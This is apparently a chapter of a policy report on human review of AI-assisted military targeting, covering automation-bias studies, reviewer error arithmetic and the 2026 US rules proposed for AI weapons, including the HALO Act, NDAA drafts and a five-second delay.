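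How much the second reviewer helps depends on what that person looks at. If 40 of the 100 errors in the middle row do not show on the screen, as when a database still lists a school as a naval facility, the first reviewer catches 50 of the 60 visible errors. A second reviewer who studies the same screen can catch at most the remaining ten, so at least 40 wrong targets get through. A second reviewer who works from recent satellite images and finds half of the 50 errors the first one missed leaves only 25.

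Adding a reviewer can also make the first one less careful. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", the tendency of people in groups to feel less responsible for a task, and suggests that systems should involve as few people as possible in a decision. If two independent reviewers each catch only 30 per cent of errors because each expects the other to check properly, 49 of every 100 wrong targets pass, about as many as with a single reviewer who catches half. Her advice conflicts with the separation of duties. Giving each reviewer a different question, such as what the building is and who is inside it, can reduce the conflict because neither can leave the work to the other.

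More checking also means rejecting more sound targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 sound targets, one reviewer rejects 45 and two together reject about 88. An army short of time may notice these missed targets before it notices the civilians it has spared.

Shereshevsky thinks the volume of targets is a more serious risk than automation bias. In his example, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. On this theory, which he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, a reviewer could catch every error and still approve far more destruction than before. He acknowledges that the theory does not rest on experiments, and that armies might pursue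 widespread targeting in a bitter urban war even without such systems.

### Training, accountability and delay

By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The evidence that training works is mixed. Cummings cites one work in favour of it and another, by Skitka and colleagues, that conflicts with the first, and the West Point comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of other traits that distinguish cadets. Even good training would not help an officer spot an error that the file gives no sign of, though it might teach the officer which kinds of file tend to be out of date.

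There is some direct experimental evidence that accountability helps. Cummings describes a study in which Skitka and colleagues required participants in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. The effect probably depends on what people expect to justify. Having to explain each wrong target gives an officer a reason to look again, but the officer has a reason to approve targets if the thing to be explained is a short target list.

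Cummings worries that an interface can weaken this sense of responsibility by acting as a "moral buffer" between users and the consequences of their actions. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a supposed authority told people to give electric shocks to a stranger, who was an actor. About 70 per cent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 per cent did when the person was out of sight. The comparison with software is loose because a human being gave those orders. The experiments are closer to the approving officer's distance from the target than to the AI's role.

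These studies give only indirect support for a forced delay, such as the legal minimum proposed in 2026. In the Tomahawk experiment, people under time pressure called on automation more often, so giving them more time might reduce their reliance on it. But none of the experiments made people wait before approving, and an officer who has to wait could still miss a wrong label. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. A delay seems most likely to help if the officer has to use it for a specific task, such as opening the latest image of the site and recording its date.

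The same review complicates the Israeli finding about detailed information, warning that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. If extra detail leads an officer to approve sound and unsound recommendations alike, it overcomes algorithm aversion but causes more wrong strikes. The detail also usually comes from the same data as the recommendation, whereas an independent source, such as an analyst who has not seen the program's answer, can contradict both.

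Supervisors could at least measure the problem by planting recommendations known to be wrong, blocking them from reaching any weapon, and counting how many the reviewers approve. The sample has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, while catching 100 of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 43 to 57. Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, since people seem to scrutinise an aid more when its accuracy varies. But the planted errors need to include difficult ones, because a reviewer who spots every bus marked as a tank may still approve a school as a target when its database entry is out of date.

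### Volunteers and trained crews

Most of this research can be criticized for not testing trained crews. A student watching gauges has little at stake, and a member of the public may never have tried to identify an aircraft before. The newer results partly support this criticism, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the Israeli personnel showed no automation bias. Figures from the general population probably exaggerate how easily a trained officer would accept an obvious mistake.

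Training does not eliminate automation bias, though. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which examines real cases, concludes that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. Experiments also leave out conditions that could make professionals perform worse, such as exhaustion, a superior demanding more targets, or months of accepting recommendations that turned out to be right. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each cadet judged only ten test aircraft, so it could hardly show loss of skill or how an officer's attention changes by the three-hundredth target of a shift. The aircraft studies also used brief recommendations, so they don't show how well people resist a wrong answer that a language model explains in fluent paragraphs.

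None of these experiments varied the approving officer's rank. The West Point cadets had not yet commissioned as second lieutenants, so their results don't show whether a colonel would catch more wrong targets than a sergeant. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Researchers could also give captains and colonels the same files, some of them wrong, and tell a random half of each group that a general had already endorsed the recommendations. That would test two assumptions behind sending a strike up the chain of command: that senior officers catch more errors, and that junior officers will still object once a superior has agreed.

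## Who must decide: rules proposed and rewritten in 2026

In June 2026, a senator introduced a bill that would give the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command final control over AI-assisted weapons. Other proposals that year would require a way to override the software, a second source for each target, or a five-second wait before an attack. Meanwhile, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy.

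### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, is mostly about buying and adopting AI faster. It requires the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. The updated directive must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

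The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. A program is not an individual, so under this wording it cannot be part of the chain. But the definition does not specify which individual must approve an attack, and the memorandum never uses the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its standard is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that chooses its own targets would meet that standard if a person could watch it and stop it, even if that person had not approved any attack beforehand.

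Another passage makes commanders at every level accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention targeting.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. Two weeks later, Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's standard, and no revised text appears to have been made public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a text and kept it internal. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret in any case.

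The Pentagon's public description of its existing policy is an unreliable guide to the next one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. Colonel Pelini made much the same mistake in 2021. The directive does not require a person in the loop for every attack. If the revision did require one, it would be much stricter than the policy it replaced.

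A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support systems recommend the targets (Gallego, 2026). He also asked which civilian harm staff were working on such systems, and requested answers by 26 June.

The revision could settle some uncertainties. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, as the directive requires for a semi-autonomous weapon. But it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it, or whether the commander who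 approved the first target would answer for a drone that hit the wrong vehicle. The article also describes uncertainty about where the directive places AI agents that plan an operation and propose it to a commander.

The language on operational authorities might have helped with the earlier problem of open access in the Army's command network prototype, because an AI system can respect an officer's authority only if the network records who holds it. The memorandum's order for a training curriculum within 120 days is more relevant to the Minab school strike. The curriculum is meant to teach staff the limitations of AI systems, and some Central Command staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. But training would not have stopped the senior officers who reportedly saw a warning about old intelligence and went ahead.

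### The HALO Act's designated commander

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. The bill would require a "designated commander" to exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control over the use of force by each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system that uses AI to recommend or engage targets. It defines the commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative command authority over the weapon.

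Taken literally, this wording almost never means the officer who has studied the target. In the war with Iran it would have meant Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, because only civilians, the President and the defense secretary, are above him in the operational chain. He could hardly have weighed each of the first day's thousand targets himself. The word "administrative" makes the right person even harder to identify, because a general in the United States who trains and equips a unit may have administrative command over it but no part in the fighting.

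Suppose a captain's drones have approval to attack rocket launchers along a stretch of coast. Their software marks a radar lorry, which is not on the approved list and will drive off in ten minutes. The bill requires "independent review and analysis of a designated commander" before a system uses force against previously unauthorised targets, so the captain's request goes through the battalion, brigade and division to the regional commander. If each of the four steps takes three minutes, the answer arrives after twelve minutes, when the lorry has already gone. The captain can also see on live video that farm workers are resting in the lorry's shade, but the regional commander gets only a short summary, which may not mention them.

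Other parts of the bill support a milder reading. The defense secretary would have 90 days to write rules under which the chain of command for these weapons mirrors the one for ordinary weapons, where commanders routinely delegate and remain responsible. The bill also lets the Pentagon name a commander as accountable for a "class of engagements", which suggests that the commander could set limits in advance. Schiff's own summary also supports this reading. Güldoğan (2026), in *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*, quotes him as wanting "humans in the chain of command" to exercise responsibility, with no mention of the highest-ranking human.

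On that reading, the admiral could authorise the brigade's colonel to add mobile radars to the list if they are at least 500 metres from any house. The colonel could speak directly to the captain and decide within the ten minutes. The admiral could still overrule her and would be accountable for delegating the decision to her. An isolated unit could keep using the authority it already had, and a crew under attack could defend itself without first reaching an admiral.

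Pentagon lawyers would probably apply the law this way, since they would write the rules and the literal version is hardly workable. But this reading removes much of the limit that the definition seems to set. If the highest-ranking officer may delegate to anyone, he may delegate to a sergeant, as somebody did in the Talon Anvil cell. The sponsors could avoid both problems by letting the designated commander delegate in writing and by setting the lowest post that may receive the authority for each kind of target. The present text does neither, and it requires interfaces to make the designated commander exercise control, which gives the literal reading some support.

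The bill has other drafting problems. Its clause on independent review lists "actions contravening applicable law" among the things that need review, which could be read to mean that a commander may approve an unlawful attack after reviewing it. This is surely a mistake, and another section prohibits unlawful uses of AI. The bill also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select *or* engage targets by itself, while the directive says "select and engage". A weapon that only identifies possible targets could therefore count as autonomous under the bill and semi-autonomous under the directive.

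The bill's main requirements apply to the Maven Smart System only if it is part of a weapon system. The bill's list of prohibited uses also covers AI in planning, intelligence and logistics.

Moving the decision to a higher rank would probably not have saved the school at Minab, because senior officers had reportedly already accepted the entry. A less prominent clause is more relevant because it would require systems to give operators timely information about the quality and sufficiency of the data they rely on. It might have forced developers to copy the warning about the Minab record into Maven, if the warning was missing there.

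Of the bill's provisions, the record-keeping rule would most clearly have changed a known outcome. The Pentagon would have to keep target selection data, the system's decision logic and the actions of the people involved, in enough detail for a later review. With such records, the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student who died in an American strike in Iraq, could have learned whether AI played a part, though the rule would not have saved him. The record would need to name the officer who made the decision, because under the literal definition the accountable person would always be the same admiral.

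The bill would also restore a rule that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extend it to fully autonomous weapons. Under that rule, an uncrewed platform that loses its link may attack only targets an authorised human operator has already selected. None of the American failures described so far involved an uncrewed weapon choosing a new target after losing contact. The Patriot battery that destroyed a British Tornado had a poor link but was crewed, so the rule would not have applied.

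### The Senate and House texts

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, on 10 June. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but set conditions for it.

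Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. It must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would turn the directive's senior reviews into law and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

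The Senate text requires designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force, whereas the HALO Act demands ultimate control. The difference matters because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having made any real decision about it. Like the directive, the Senate text requires appropriate levels of human judgment without defining them, but it applies this requirement more widely. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless the process incorporates such judgment, which would cover software that the directive exempts because it is not a weapon. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, makes a similar point about the proposed controls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the Pentagon had used many decision-support systems to plan strikes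 on Iran and would now need some kind of governance for those too.

An override would have done little in the cases where crews fired on the wrong aircraft. The captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew both had the power to hold fire, but they fired because they wrongly believed the aircraft were threats. The repository might have done more, since eleven days passed between the losses of the Tornado and the American F/A-18, and a shared record of near misses could have shown how common the problem was. But the military already knew from exercises that encrypted identification often failed, and had not acted.

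The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

In the House, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a separate bill on 17 July, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", human supervision alone could satisfy this requirement. A much more demanding rule would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI for five years after the bill became law. Missile defence would be exempt.

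This idea is sound in principle because it gives the reviewer an independent source. It would have required officers using Israel's Lavender program to consider evidence other than the score.

At Minab, though, a commander could have obeyed the rule by checking an AI-generated recommendation against a non-AI source, the old, human-made database entry, which wrongly listed the school as a naval facility. A recent satellite image, examined by a person, would probably have shown a playground. The law should therefore require a source that is recent and independent of the original record, whether or not software helped to produce it. It is also unclear whether AI generated this target, so the rule might not have applied.

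Representative Ilhan Omar made a more modest proposal in the House. Her text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), would expand an existing reporting requirement to include an assessment of how the use of lethal autonomous weapons ensures "human command responsibility". Without itself designating a responsible post, the report could show Congress that nobody had done so.

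### Five seconds

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it would exclude defensive systems that have to react at once. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator would merely rubber-stamp the engagement.

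Five seconds is long compared with a computer's reaction and short compared with almost any human decision in this history.

| Case | Time for each decision | Effect of a five-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One commander making the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for | 3.6 seconds | Limits the commander to 720 an hour |
| The invented officer who accepts forty vehicles in four minutes | 6 seconds | None |
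| The Israeli officer who described checking Lavender's targets | About 20 seconds | None |
| The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | About a minute | None, and the rule would probably exempt a defensive system |
| The officers who accepted the old record at Minab | Not public | Probably none, since they had already received a warning |

Even at the 5,000 targets a day that officials have predicted, one person could wait five seconds for each and finish in just under seven hours. The effect of the wait also depends a lot on when the clock starts. If forty recommendations appear together and one five-second wait covers them all, the officer may accept the whole list after five seconds.

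The best argument for the proposal is that it would stop a force from drifting into full automation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* warns that an operator can comply with the current directive by authorising a recommendation he has only scanned, and that the force can automate the next step without any approval. A legal minimum delay would at least give someone time to object. However, the evidence that a delay alone improves decisions is indirect, and commanders would be most tempted to waive the rule in the fast operations where it is supposed to matter.

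The same group took a better position in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to require that a human operator approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgment. This requirement is harder to enforce than a set number of seconds, because somebody has to decide how much time and information is enough. But it covers information as well as time, and a lack of correct information caused most of the failures described so far.

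### The case for a flexible standard

The Pentagon has long defended the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording is deliberate because the right level changes with the environment. For example, a procedure that suits a planning staff could endanger a ship's crew.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS another reason. He said the technology moves so fast that a new policy could be out of date within six months, and the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries bring into battle. Congress is slow to amend a law, but the department can revise a directive at any time.

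Americans for Responsible Innovation sees that as the weakness of a directive, since officials can also remove a safeguard without a vote. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's update under President Biden and co-wrote the aircraft identification experiments, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. But he thought Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that a person have a central role in decisions on force.

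A weapon's category can also depend on how people use it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack, according to Just Security. The same drone could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the procedure its operator follows, which would be hard to capture in a law about design.

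The argument for flexibility is convincing on time and procedure but much weaker on authority and records. A ship's captain and a planning staff need different amounts of time, but in both cases the military can name in advance the post that decides, and software can record who made the decision. Those requirements would take almost no time in battle and would not go out of date when a supplier released a better model.

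### The defence bill in December

Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December. The House had approved its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. Most Democrats in both chambers objected to the war with Iran, so the dispute had little to do with the AI provisions.

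On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, began the procedure for a vote on a "shell bill", an almost empty text that leaders fill in later. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, writes that the bill would temporarily extend government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December, and might also include the defence bill. Thune thought the wording might come out that weekend. Until then, nobody outside the negotiations could tell which AI provisions had survived.

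Some lawmakers feared that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Thune was more hopeful, saying it had come together well enough to pass if attached to another bill. The main obstacle was a demand from Democrats, led by Senator Tammy Duckworth, to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, rejected any such limit that the President opposed.

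If the bill fails, its provisions and the HALO Act lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January. They could return fairly quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate's AI text, as next in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. He would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Limits set by a supplier

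A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model is used in Maven, raised the question of whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. Early in 2026 Anthropic objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. The government moved to end certain contracts, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, alleging unlawful retaliation. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that both cases were still pending in June and that Hegseth had refused to reconsider the label.

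The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a strong case against a remote off-switch. A company's staff are outside the chain of command and may not know why a strike is urgent, and a crew that loses its software during an attack could die. A limit written into the contract is easier to defend, because the military knows before signing what the tool will not do, and a commander who needs that function can buy another tool. The supplier may also know better than the customer where its model is unreliable. Still, a company's terms are a poor substitute for law, because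 they cover only that company's product, and another supplier may set no limits.

Neither side's rule would have prevented any of the strikes described so far. People approved the attack on Minab, so a ban on fully autonomous use would not have covered it, and no supplier caused a strike to go wrong by switching something off.

### Autonomous Warfare Command and the UN talks

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October. The command is still only a proposal. The President can create it himself if he notifies Congress, but the commander needs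 Senate confirmation and some of the planned budget powers may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate's defence bill would set up a similar body with its own career fields and authority over operational testing.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons. It does not settle who may order them to fire, so it would not have corrected any past failure of authority. Dedicated careers could produce operators who know how their systems fail, which Maven's users often had to learn on the job. But having one headquarters both field weapons quickly and test them could weaken the tests. If the HALO Act passed as written, the new four-star officer might have administrative command over a drone that another four-star officer was using in a war, and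 both would meet the definition of designated commander.

The United Nations' *New Agenda for Peace* had called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported during the summer that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because states could not agree on how to define such weapons. A ban might cover Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly choose and attack a target without an operator, but it would not have covered the strikes on Flight 655, Mosul or Minab, which people ordered.
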